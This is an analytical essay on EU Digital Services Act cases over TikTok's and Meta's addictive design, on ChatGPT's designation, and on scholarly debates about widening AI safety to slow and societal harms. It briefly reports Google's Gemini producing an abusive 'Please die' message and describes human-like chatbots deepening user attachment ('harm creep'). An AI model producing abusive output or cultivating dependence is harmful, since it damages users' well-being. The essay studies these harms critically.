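The Commission's cases on addictive design are the clearest attempt so far to use the Act against a slow harm. On 6 February 2026, it announced a preliminary finding against TikTok over its infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommender system. According to its announcement, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok had not adequately assessed how these features could harm users' physical and mental well-being. The Commission argues that a constant supply of new videos puts people into "autopilot mode", and cites research that this may lead to compulsive behaviour.

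It also accused TikTok of disregarding signs of compulsive use, including how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. No incident scheme would record either, because a 14-year-old opening an app at one in the morning does not count as an incident, even if it happens on a hundred nights.

On 10 July the European Commission made much the same finding about Instagram and Facebook. *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) accuses their owner, Meta, of ignoring available information about minors' use at night. In both cases the investigators examined the company's risk assessments, internal data and documents, and answers to their questions. They also reviewed scientific research and interviewed experts, including some in behavioural addiction.

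The Commission considered the companies' existing safeguards weak. Users could easily dismiss the screen-time tools. Parental controls required time and skill from parents, and Meta had put some of its advice and links to mental health resources on a separate "safety centre" page.

The Commission wants both companies to change the design of their services. For TikTok, it suggests disabling infinite scroll "over time", adding effective screen-time breaks (including at night), and adapting the recommender system. For Meta, it suggests turning off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and making recommendations "less engagement-oriented". These changes would go much further than the three-hourly reminders in California's law on companion chatbots.

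The evidence supports the charge of inadequate assessment better than it supports the demand for a redesign. Article 34 requires a diligent assessment, so TikTok breached it if it ignored an obvious indicator, whatever that indicator would have shown. The Commission does not have to prove that the app made any particular teenager ill. A redesign, however, has to be proportionate, and that depends on how much harm the current design does and how much of it the redesign would prevent. Late-night use is a sign of possible harm, but some teenagers may scroll at night because they already sleep badly. The Meta announcement contains no estimate of how many people use the apps compulsively, or how much worse off they are.

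The companies could produce better evidence by running experiments. In an invented example, a platform randomly divides two million teenage users into two equal groups. One group gets a night-time reminder that they can dismiss with a tap, and the other gets a break that they cannot skip. After a month, 11% of the first group and 7% of the second still use the app after midnight on most school nights. The platform has learned, without having to identify a victim, that the stricter break keeps about 40,000 teenagers from using the app that late on most school nights. To learn whether they slept better or were happier, it would also have to survey a sample of them.

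Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025, and a potential fine of 6% of that would be about $11 billion.

Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) describes the legal basis of the finding against Meta as contestable, and the decision as easier to understand in strategic and symbolic terms. Articles 34 and 35 do not mention infinite scroll or define excessive use. But Article 35 includes changes to a service's design among the measures a company may need to take, so the Commission's general approach has some support in the text. The dispute is more likely to be about whether these particular changes are proportionate.

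### Harm from a sequence of videos

In November the European Commission turned to what TikTok's feed recommends. The feed shows users more of whatever kind of video they watch, and *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes how this can draw people into "rabbit holes" of content about sadness, isolation or body image. Each video might be harmless or even helpful on its own, like each reply in the chatbot conversations that Li and colleagues imagine.

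*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials said this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major social media platform's engagement-based recommender system. They also said that TikTok had identified some of the issues in its own risk assessments but had failed to analyse them properly or set appropriate safeguards. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) notes that the findings have implications for other very large platforms with similar feeds.

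### What the published assessments contain

Many of the companies' risk assessments first became public in late 2024. Bernard (2024), in *Reading the Systemic Risk Assessments for Major Speech Platforms*, found that Meta had divided the Act's categories into seven specific risks and added an eighth, for deceptive and misleading content. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) examined reports from eight platforms and found that only Facebook and Instagram, both owned by Meta, followed the same approach. The paper attributes the differences to a lack of official guidance on method.

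Using seven methods for eight platforms makes the results very hard to compare. If one company rates the risk to minors as "medium" and another rates it as "low", a reader can't tell whether the second service is safer or its owner uses a more generous scale. The variety might be useful if regulators were experimenting to see which method worked best.

The Commission's preliminary findings, which the companies can still contest, also serve as a review of some of these assessments. The assessments the Commission criticises named broad risks but left out data that would have shown how serious those risks were. TikTok's omitted night-time use, and Meta's did not cover features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. In a separate case about scam advertisements, the Commission found that Meta had not properly assessed how severe or probable the risk was.

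Auditors may not catch such omissions, because they too need a standard to audit against. Without an agreed method, they can more easily check whether a company followed its own procedure than whether that procedure was any good. *Doing Audits Right?* examines how sampling and legal analysis of content could make assessments and audits more rigorous. These methods suit illegal content, because an auditor can estimate from a random sample how many posts break the law. Addictive design is much harder to audit this way, because the auditor would have to sample people's use over weeks or months, and every video in the sample might be legal.

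The first official overview of systemic risks had similar weaknesses. The Commission produced it with the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, and drew on data from the platforms. According to Agence Europe's *Commission identifies “massive risks” on online platforms*, the two bodies saw massive risks but considered the companies' management of them generally effective. The Commission has since preliminarily found TikTok's and Meta's safeguards inadequate.

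*Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) criticises the overview for covering only risks that had already materialised, although the Act also covers foreseeable ones. This makes the overview more like an incident database. The paper adds that readers cannot tell which source supports which claim, and that the overview does not examine how prominent each risk is or how often it recurs across services and countries. The overview is therefore little help to a reader who wants to know whether compulsive use is growing.

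### ChatGPT and other chatbots

The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. The Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives OpenAI until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, which include assessing risks to minors and to users' mental well-being. ChatGPT appears to be the only stand-alone chatbot the Commission has designated.

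It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The Act defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million users in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation. But *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points out that most people do not experience ChatGPT as a search engine. Someone who confides in it every evening may never trigger a web search.

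Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for including these conversations anyway. Article 34 covers a service's "related systems", which could include the chat function, and the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. But they note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging service, a precedent OpenAI could cite for a narrower reading. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that ChatGPT should count as a hybrid of a search engine and a platform. That classification would better fit how people use ChatGPT, and would probably make the conversations harder to exclude.

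Even if the Act covers the conversations, it refers to *serious* negative consequences for mental well-being. The trials of chatbots found that a warm manner can increase attachment, but they did not find that it makes people measurably unhappier over a month. OpenAI would have good reason to assess dependence, but it could plausibly conclude that the risk was small.

Other chatbots may come under the Act because companies build them into other services. A Commission source told Agence Europe (*ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*) that the conclusion about ChatGPT would have been different if it had been part of a social network, as Grok is on X. The Commission had earlier said that large AI models could fall under the Act if they were integrated into a service it had already designated. The same model could therefore require a yearly assessment inside a large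 social network but none as a separate app with 40 million users.

Researchers are already using the Act to study one such case. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch has obtained access as a vetted researcher to investigate whether the AI summaries in Google's search results take readers away from news sites. This would be a slow harm to media pluralism. Nobody would report one lost click, but a newspaper could close after losing enough of them. Once OpenAI's duties apply, it will have to open ChatGPT to similar research, include its new advertising system in its risk assessment, and publish a repository of the advertisements.

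### Contesting a company's account of itself

The Commission issued at least six sets of preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta in 2026.

| Date | Company | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February | TikTok | Addictive design |
| 29 April | Meta | Age checks for children under 13 |
| 10 July | Meta | Addictive design |
| July | TikTok | Protection of minors |
| 6 November | TikTok | Rabbit holes |
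| 3 December | Meta | Scam advertisements |

As of early December, the European Commission does not appear to have made a final decision in either case on addictive design. Preliminary findings give a company the right to see the evidence and reply, but they don't require it to change anything.

The duty to assess a feature before launch has worked faster. In April 2024 the Commission opened proceedings over TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded users with points for watching videos, because it suspected that TikTok had launched the rewards without properly assessing their addictive effect. TikTok suspended them within days, and that August it made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU permanently. The rewards were a new experiment in two countries, so giving them up was much easier than redesigning the feed on which TikTok's whole business depends.

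The investigation of Meta's established features began on 16 May 2024 and took nearly 26 months to reach a preliminary finding. Meanwhile, Meta committed to making it easier to report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions, as described in the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA*. But these commitments satisfy a different part of the Act, which requires companies to provide specific tools. Officials can check whether a reporting button exists more easily than whether a feed is too absorbing.

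The scam case illustrates what can go wrong when companies assess their own risks. Meta identified the risk from scam advertisements, but the risk remained largely unchanged over the company's first four annual assessments, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Meanwhile, millions of these advertisements had generated billions of impressions in the EU. If the preliminary finding is right, Meta fulfilled its duty to identify the risk in all four assessments but did not do enough to reduce it.

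In that case the Commission could also use public evidence and complaints forwarded by the Irish, Czech and Austrian regulators, because people who lose money to a scam often know it. Reports of individual losses can help prove a systemic failure. Compulsive use generates fewer complaints, since people may not notice it or may blame themselves, so the Commission depends more on the company's own data. The Commission could challenge TikTok over night-time use because it knew to ask for that figure.

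It will have to work out the equivalent for ChatGPT. One candidate is the share of emotionally attached users who showed the same signs a year earlier, which OpenAI's weekly estimate does not measure.

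## Arguments over whether safety rules should cover slow and societal harms

The European Commission can question OpenAI about its users' mental well-being because the Digital Services Act lists that subject. Most AI safety rules give regulators no basis for asking such questions, and researchers disagree about whether they should. The dispute is partly about what "safety" means, but it also has practical consequences because lawmakers tend to attach deadlines and penalties to whatever they classify as a safety problem.

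### Keeping safety narrow

In *Risk of What?*, Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025) defend a fairly narrow definition. They start from system safety, the field whose lessons Dobbe applies to AI. Engineers in that field consider a system safe if its risk of harm, a combination of likelihood and severity, is acceptable. They have traditionally counted only physical harm to people, property and the environment. Fearnley and colleagues would add psychological harm but leave out systemic harms, such as entrenched discrimination or weaker democratic norms, which extend beyond individuals to communities or the structure of society.

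They define psychological harm broadly, as emotional or mental suffering or distress, so even frustration counts. A chatbot that frustrates users can still be safe, because a risk of mild frustration may be acceptable.

Fearnley and colleagues draw the line mainly according to what engineers can assess. Psychologists have scales for distress, and health services collect data on mental illness. Engineers could also adapt existing techniques such as the bow-tie diagram, which has an unwanted event at its centre, possible causes on the left and consequences on the right. The event might be abusive output, like the message ending "Please die" that Google's Gemini produced in 2024 after a user asked about households headed by grandparents. Engineers then add controls on both sides, such as more testing beforehand and limits on use afterwards. Fearnley and colleagues think such methods would fail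 for systemic harms, which develop over long periods and also depend on political decisions, culture and the economy. Testing a model's outputs might not reveal these harms.

They also worry about overloading the field, and quote the philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained that a 2023 summit declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti similarly argues that the US agency for workplace safety protects workers from physical harm, and nobody expects it to prevent discrimination or find jobs for laid-off workers.

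But Albergotti's comparison works because the United States has a separate agency for discrimination at work. A narrow definition of safety does little damage if another body has the power to deal with what it excludes. Discrimination by AI systems is already illegal in many settings, but few countries have an agency responsible for people's growing reliance on chatbots. Fearnley and colleagues assign the remaining harms to "ethical AI", a broader category that contains safe AI, but a company can ignore an ethical framework much more easily than a safety law.

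The line between safety harms and systemic harms is also blurred. One of their examples is Dora, an automated assistant that phones patients for Britain's National Health Service. If Dora handles all the easy cases, clinicians may see only difficult ones and burn out sooner. Burnout counts as psychological harm under their definition, but it builds up over months, depends on staffing as well as software, and has no single unwanted event to put at the centre of a bow-tie diagram. Some slow harms therefore fall inside their definition of safety, though their methods may work little better for these than for systemic harms.

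Under a narrow definition of safety, the parents' distress in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal would count as a harm, but the discrimination in the tax authority's model would not. Yet the privacy regulator could establish the discrimination from documents, while it would have been very hard to work out how much of the distress the model caused. The argument for a narrow definition is convincing about what an engineer can assess before a product's release, but less convincing about what a law should cover, since governments can also use surveys, registries and court orders.

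### Looking beyond the model

Other writers think safety work concentrates too much on AI models and neglects the places where people use them. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, argues that current rules encourage each company to reduce the hazards in its own component, but nobody checks whether these efforts reduce harm overall. It compares this with the response to Hurricane Katrina, which killed nearly 1,400 people. The focus on New Orleans's failed levees led to a $14.5 billion flood control system, but depleted public services and crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the deaths.

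The essay recommends a sociotechnical approach, which means analysing people, organisations and technology together. Policymakers would start with a harm, map everything that contributes to it, and then choose where to intervene.

The essay's worked example is the creation and sharing of sexual images without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones. Developers can block some outputs, but dataset compilers can also remove abusive images before any developer uses them, payment companies can refuse to serve sites that sell them, and platforms can take them down. In 2024 the White House obtained voluntary commitments from several of these groups, and a 2025 US law requires platforms to remove such images when a victim notifies them. The essay also recommends that organisations that work with victims help decide what counts as abuse, because companies lack the independence and expertise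 to do this alone.

Working backwards from a harm seems a good approach when people already recognise the harm. Victims of image abuse can often point to the picture, and people widely agree that the abuse is wrong. Policymakers can't work backwards from a harm that nobody has noticed, and they would struggle with one that many of the people affected regard as a benefit.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay also recommends that organisations deploying AI assess only the harms of their own use of it, not the full range of risks, which would keep their workload reasonable. However, a school, a bank and a clinic could each conclude that its own chatbot did little harm without considering people who deal with chatbots all day. Someone else, presumably the policymakers drawing the map, would have to consider them.

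In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026) applies a similar argument to international policy. She distinguishes model risks, such as help with biological weapons, from deployment risks, which depend on the institution using a system and the society around it. Her examples of deployment risks include credit scores that quietly exclude informal workers and automated welfare systems that offer no appeal. She argues that transparency reports and risk ratings work only where courts, regulators and journalists can act on them, so a model that is safe in one country may be unsafe in another.

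A related criticism in *Beyond Safe Models* (Terren, 2025) is that the EU's AI Act puts a multinational with its own legal team in the same risk class as a small recruitment platform using an off-the-shelf tool. Terren adds that monitoring under the Act focuses on technical compliance and serious incidents, with little attention to an organisation's incentives or to long-term social effects.

Some of Orembo's examples do not require a wider definition of safety. She cites a UN scientific panel's finding that AI systems have mistranslated "antibiotics" as "insecticides". A conventional safety test would catch this error if it covered the language concerned. An AI safety institute could not fix a welfare system that lacks appeals, because it has no power to set up a court. Orembo proposes a regional institute under the African Union, since Africa's 54 countries are unlikely to be able to build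 one each. The regional institute could at least produce evidence about both problems.

### Harm to groups and to society

Some legal scholars question the more basic assumption that the law should look for harm in what happens to each individual. Viljoen (2021), in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, gives the example of two men with the same tattoo. Adam, a former gang member, posts a photograph of his tattoo on a website for enthusiasts and labels it as a gang sign, hoping to help identify other members. A company buys the website and uses its photographs to train recognition software for the police. The police then detain the second man, Ben, because his tattoo matches.

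Stronger privacy rights for Adam would not help Ben, because Adam shared his photograph willingly and approves of the result. The story is hypothetical, but the FBI has given 19 companies and academic groups access to images of thousands of prisoners' tattoos to help develop tattoo recognition software.

Viljoen calls the relation between Adam and the company vertical, and the relation between Adam and Ben horizontal. Privacy law mostly governs vertical relations, through consent and contracts. But horizontal relations make data valuable, since companies collect data about some people to predict or influence the behaviour of others who resemble them. Ben's interest also does not depend on Adam in particular, because if Adam deleted his photograph, the software could learn the same thing from other people's. Viljoen concludes that individual rights cannot represent everyone with a stake in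 how companies use data, and that people need to decide on those uses collectively, through democratic institutions.

One could reply that Ben is an identifiable person with an obvious grievance, and that a law could protect him from being detained because of a tattoo, whoever supplied the photograph. So the example does more to undermine reliance on consent than to show that individual harm is the wrong unit. Viljoen's argument is stronger when the effect on each person is too slight for them to complain about.

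Democratic control might not help Ben, because a majority might vote for the gang database. Viljoen could object to that result, since she judges data practices by whether they create or deepen social inequality. But then Ben's protection comes from a principle of equality, which a court could also enforce.

*Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021) distinguishes three kinds of harm that often occur together. If a biased facial recognition system leads to discrimination against a Black man, he suffers individual harm. Collective harm is the sum of such harms to everyone in the same position. Societal harm affects an interest that everyone shares, including people the system never scans. In this example, that interest is living in a society that treats its citizens equally.

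Smuha gives three reasons why lawsuits by individuals often fail to protect such interests. People may not know that a system has harmed them (the knowledge gap problem). The harm to each person may be too small to justify the cost of suing (the threshold problem). Or they may have accepted the practice for a personal benefit, even though it affects others (the egocentrism problem). Lawsuits over the hypothetical credit model with a two-point gap in approvals would face at least the first two problems.

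She takes her solutions from environmental law, which faced similar difficulties with pollution. Public bodies would have to publish an assessment of an AI project's effects on society and let anyone comment on it. An agency modelled on the European Environment Agency would monitor those effects and publish its findings. Members of the public could challenge official decisions about AI without showing that they had been harmed personally.

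A sceptic might say that societal harm is only individual harm spread across many people, since the interest in an equal society belongs to the people who live in it. Even then, Smuha's remedies could be useful, because a loss shared by millions may give none of them enough reason to sue. A more serious difficulty is that damage to the rule of law is much harder for officials to measure than air pollution. Smuha acknowledges this and suggests breaking societal interests into concrete elements, as existing rule-of-law indices do.

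In *Collective Societal Risks* (2026), Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) similarly found that EU law does not explicitly aim to protect society from the combined effect of many individually lawful design decisions. It compares AI with medicines and food additives, which companies must assess for risk before selling them. The comparison has limits, because researchers can test a medicine by giving it to one group and withholding it from another, but they cannot run such a trial on a whole country's public debate. The agency wants regulators to apply existing laws better and proposes no new ones. It concedes that attributing responsibility would be difficult.

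Teo (2025) makes the most abstract version of the argument in *Artificial intelligence and its ‘slow violence’ to human rights*, which applies Nixon's term "slow violence" to gradual damage to the foundations of human rights. She describes this damage at three levels. First, people are increasingly unable to understand or contest what AI systems do to them, although human rights were meant to give them that power. Second, the original justifications for particular rights, such as privacy and freedom of thought, no longer fit the ways AI can affect people. Third, even broad interpretations of human dignity, on which all human rights rest, may not cover some of the new problems.

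A regulator would have trouble testing these claims, and human rights law may be more adaptable than the claims imply. Smuha mentions the Urgenda case of 2019, in which Dutch campaigners successfully invoked individual human rights against their government over climate change, a slow and collective harm. She adds that courts typically still require proof of individual harm, so the case may be hard to repeat for AI.

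### Safety or accountability

Some critics would rather give up the language of safety than widen it. In *Safety Theater in Anthropomorphic AI*, Maeda and Buening (2026) describe "harm creep", in which people use a human-like chatbot as its maker intends and the harm grows as they become attached to it. A company that sees this harm as a malfunction or a user's mistake will try to give the chatbot a kinder, more responsible personality. But people may become more attached to that personality, so the safety work could make the problem worse while leaving users responsible for managing it. Maeda and Buening call this "safety theater" and want outside monitoring and limits on companies' incentives to profit from attachment.

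The trial by Kirk and colleagues supports only part of this argument, since warmer versions of a model increased attachment but did not measurably harm emotional health. A safeguard that directs a suicidal user to a crisis line also has practical value. Researchers could test the claim by randomly assigning users to a chatbot with or without a particular safeguard and comparing their attachment months later.

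In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) analysed 75 safety-related documents from three generative AI companies and found that the documents spread responsibility among companies, users and governments while leaving accountability unclear. This shows how companies write about safety, which may differ from how they behave.

Brian J. Chen, policy director of the research institute Data & Society, fears that the word "safety" narrows the choice of remedies. *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (Chen, 2023) draws on Naomi Murakawa's history of the Truman administration, which promised Black Americans a "right to safety" from lawless violence. In Murakawa's account, policy then shifted from ending violence to modernising the police, which contributed to the growth of American prisons. Chen thinks campaigners against AI's harms could similarly end up supervising audits, unable to challenge the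 surveillance and loss of worker power that make AI profitable.

He accepts that AI should be safe. His warning is about what could happen, and the evidence for it so far is mixed. The European Commission's demands that TikTok and Meta redesign their feeds came out of the kind of risk assessment he distrusts, although neither company has had to comply yet. Dropping the word would also lose some of the broad agreement on preventing injuries.

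### What widening would cost

Researchers can measure few slow harms well. Even for conversations about suicide, where they can count bad replies, the exposure-based estimate by Mengesha and colleagues depends heavily on one company's figures. Causes are even harder to establish. Smuha points out that a societal harm may come from several components of one system, several people in the organisation using it, and a network of such organisations, and may have no single cause. If a law imposed penalties for such harms, companies could spend years contesting each finding.

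A wider definition would also require officials to settle questions of value. If the law covered isolation, for example, they would have to decide whether a widower who talks to a chatbot every evening is worse off. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, calls safety a "boundary object", a concept loose enough that groups can work together while understanding it differently. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 was mainly about mass casualties and very large financial losses, whereas a 2022 White House blueprint also counted discrimination as a safety matter, so a model could satisfy either and fail the other. Vagueness about safety helps politicians form a coalition but makes a law hard to enforce.

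Broader rules could also weaken enforcement. A regulator that supervises ten subjects instead of two will do less about each unless it gets more staff, and companies may put their effort into whichever subject is easiest. Weaker enforcement matters most for harms that leave no time to correct course, such as attacks by AI agents.

Surveillance may be the drawback that supporters of broader safety rules discuss least. If harm lies in a pattern of conversations, a person or program has to examine that pattern. Researchers are already developing methods for this. *Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI* (2026), for example, presents one that draws on a user's conversation history.

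Such monitoring would also make many mistakes. Suppose 0.15% of a chatbot's users are heavily attached to it, as OpenAI estimates for ChatGPT, and a program detects 90% of them while wrongly flagging only 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would correctly flag 1,350 and wrongly flag 9,985, so only about one in eight flagged users would be heavily attached.

Being flagged can also harm users. In interviews for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), users of AI companions said that safety interventions had left them feeling stigmatised and disempowered. One had filed a disability rights complaint against OpenAI. Participants distinguished safeguards that respected their autonomy from those that felt controlling or shaming, and did not reject all safeguards. One participant who was generally positive about AI wanted addiction recognised as a harm in its own right.

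Regulators could avoid much of this by measuring populations without identifying individuals. An agency might survey a new sample of 20,000 volunteers each year. At the same rate of attachment, it would find only about 30 heavily attached people, and would probably miss a 50% increase from one year to the next. Protecting privacy this way therefore makes the estimates less precise, though a larger sample would help. Volunteers may also differ from other users.

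Public posts are another source, and researchers can study them without access to private conversations. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) tracks what Reddit users write about AI harms, and finds both gradual shifts and sudden spikes after companies release or update models. But people do not post about changes they have not noticed, and a spike may partly reflect how much attention a release received.

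### Events, measurement and powers

People who call for wider safety rules may want any of three remedies, which have different costs.

- More categories of event. A law could require companies to report near misses, or psychological illness linked to a chatbot.
- Regular measurement without a trigger. A company or public agency would measure something every year, such as how many users show signs of dependence, whether or not anyone had complained.
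- Powers to change design or ownership. A regulator could order a company to turn off a feature, or lawmakers could give the public control over data that companies now control.

The table shows which remedy each argument mainly supports. It omits Teo's argument because she only outlines a new model of accountability.

| Argument | Main remedy |
|---|---|
| Fearnley and colleagues: add psychological harm only | More categories of event, and controls built into products |
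| Knight First Amendment Institute: start from harms | Changes to design and practice at many organisations, with monitoring in real use |
| Orembo: examine deployment in Africa | Measurement by a regional institute |
| Smuha: protect society's interests | Measurement by a public agency, and rights to challenge decisions |
| Viljoen: govern relations between people | Democratic control of data |
| Maeda and Buening: replace safety with accountability | Outside monitoring, and less power for companies |
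| Chen: confront the economics of AI | Changes in economic power |

Adding event categories to existing reporting systems is the smallest change, but it would do the least about slow harm. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) describes chatbot conversations in which each reply was appropriate and "harm emerged from the pattern". A new category does not help if nobody can say when to report something under it. If lawmakers made the category broad enough to include such patterns, authorities could receive more reports than they could use. The European Commission interprets the AI Act's rights category narrowly for this reason.

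Regular measurement requires less agreement about values. People who disagree about whether reliance on chatbots is bad can still agree to measure how common it is, although they may argue over the questions. Fearnley and colleagues' practical objection also has less force here. They doubt that engineers assessing a product can predict systemic harms, but a public agency would be observing what had already happened. However, most of the intrusion on privacy comes from measurement, and measurement can replace action, as the European Commission's preliminary findings on Meta and scam advertisements suggest.

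Powers over design and ownership could reduce a slow harm directly, but they do the most damage if the regulator has misjudged the problem. A regulator should need stronger evidence for decisions that are harder to reverse. Turning off autoplay by default for six months, in a randomly chosen half of accounts, would inconvenience users little and would produce evidence about what autoplay does. Transferring control of a company's data to a public body would be much harder to undo, and no evidence about emotional dependence on chatbots is yet strong enough to justify it on that ground alone. Viljoen and Chen would probably answer that their case is based on inequality and economic power, not on proof of psychological harm. That is a legitimate reason to change who owns or controls AI, but people who reject their politics will not accept it as a finding about safety.
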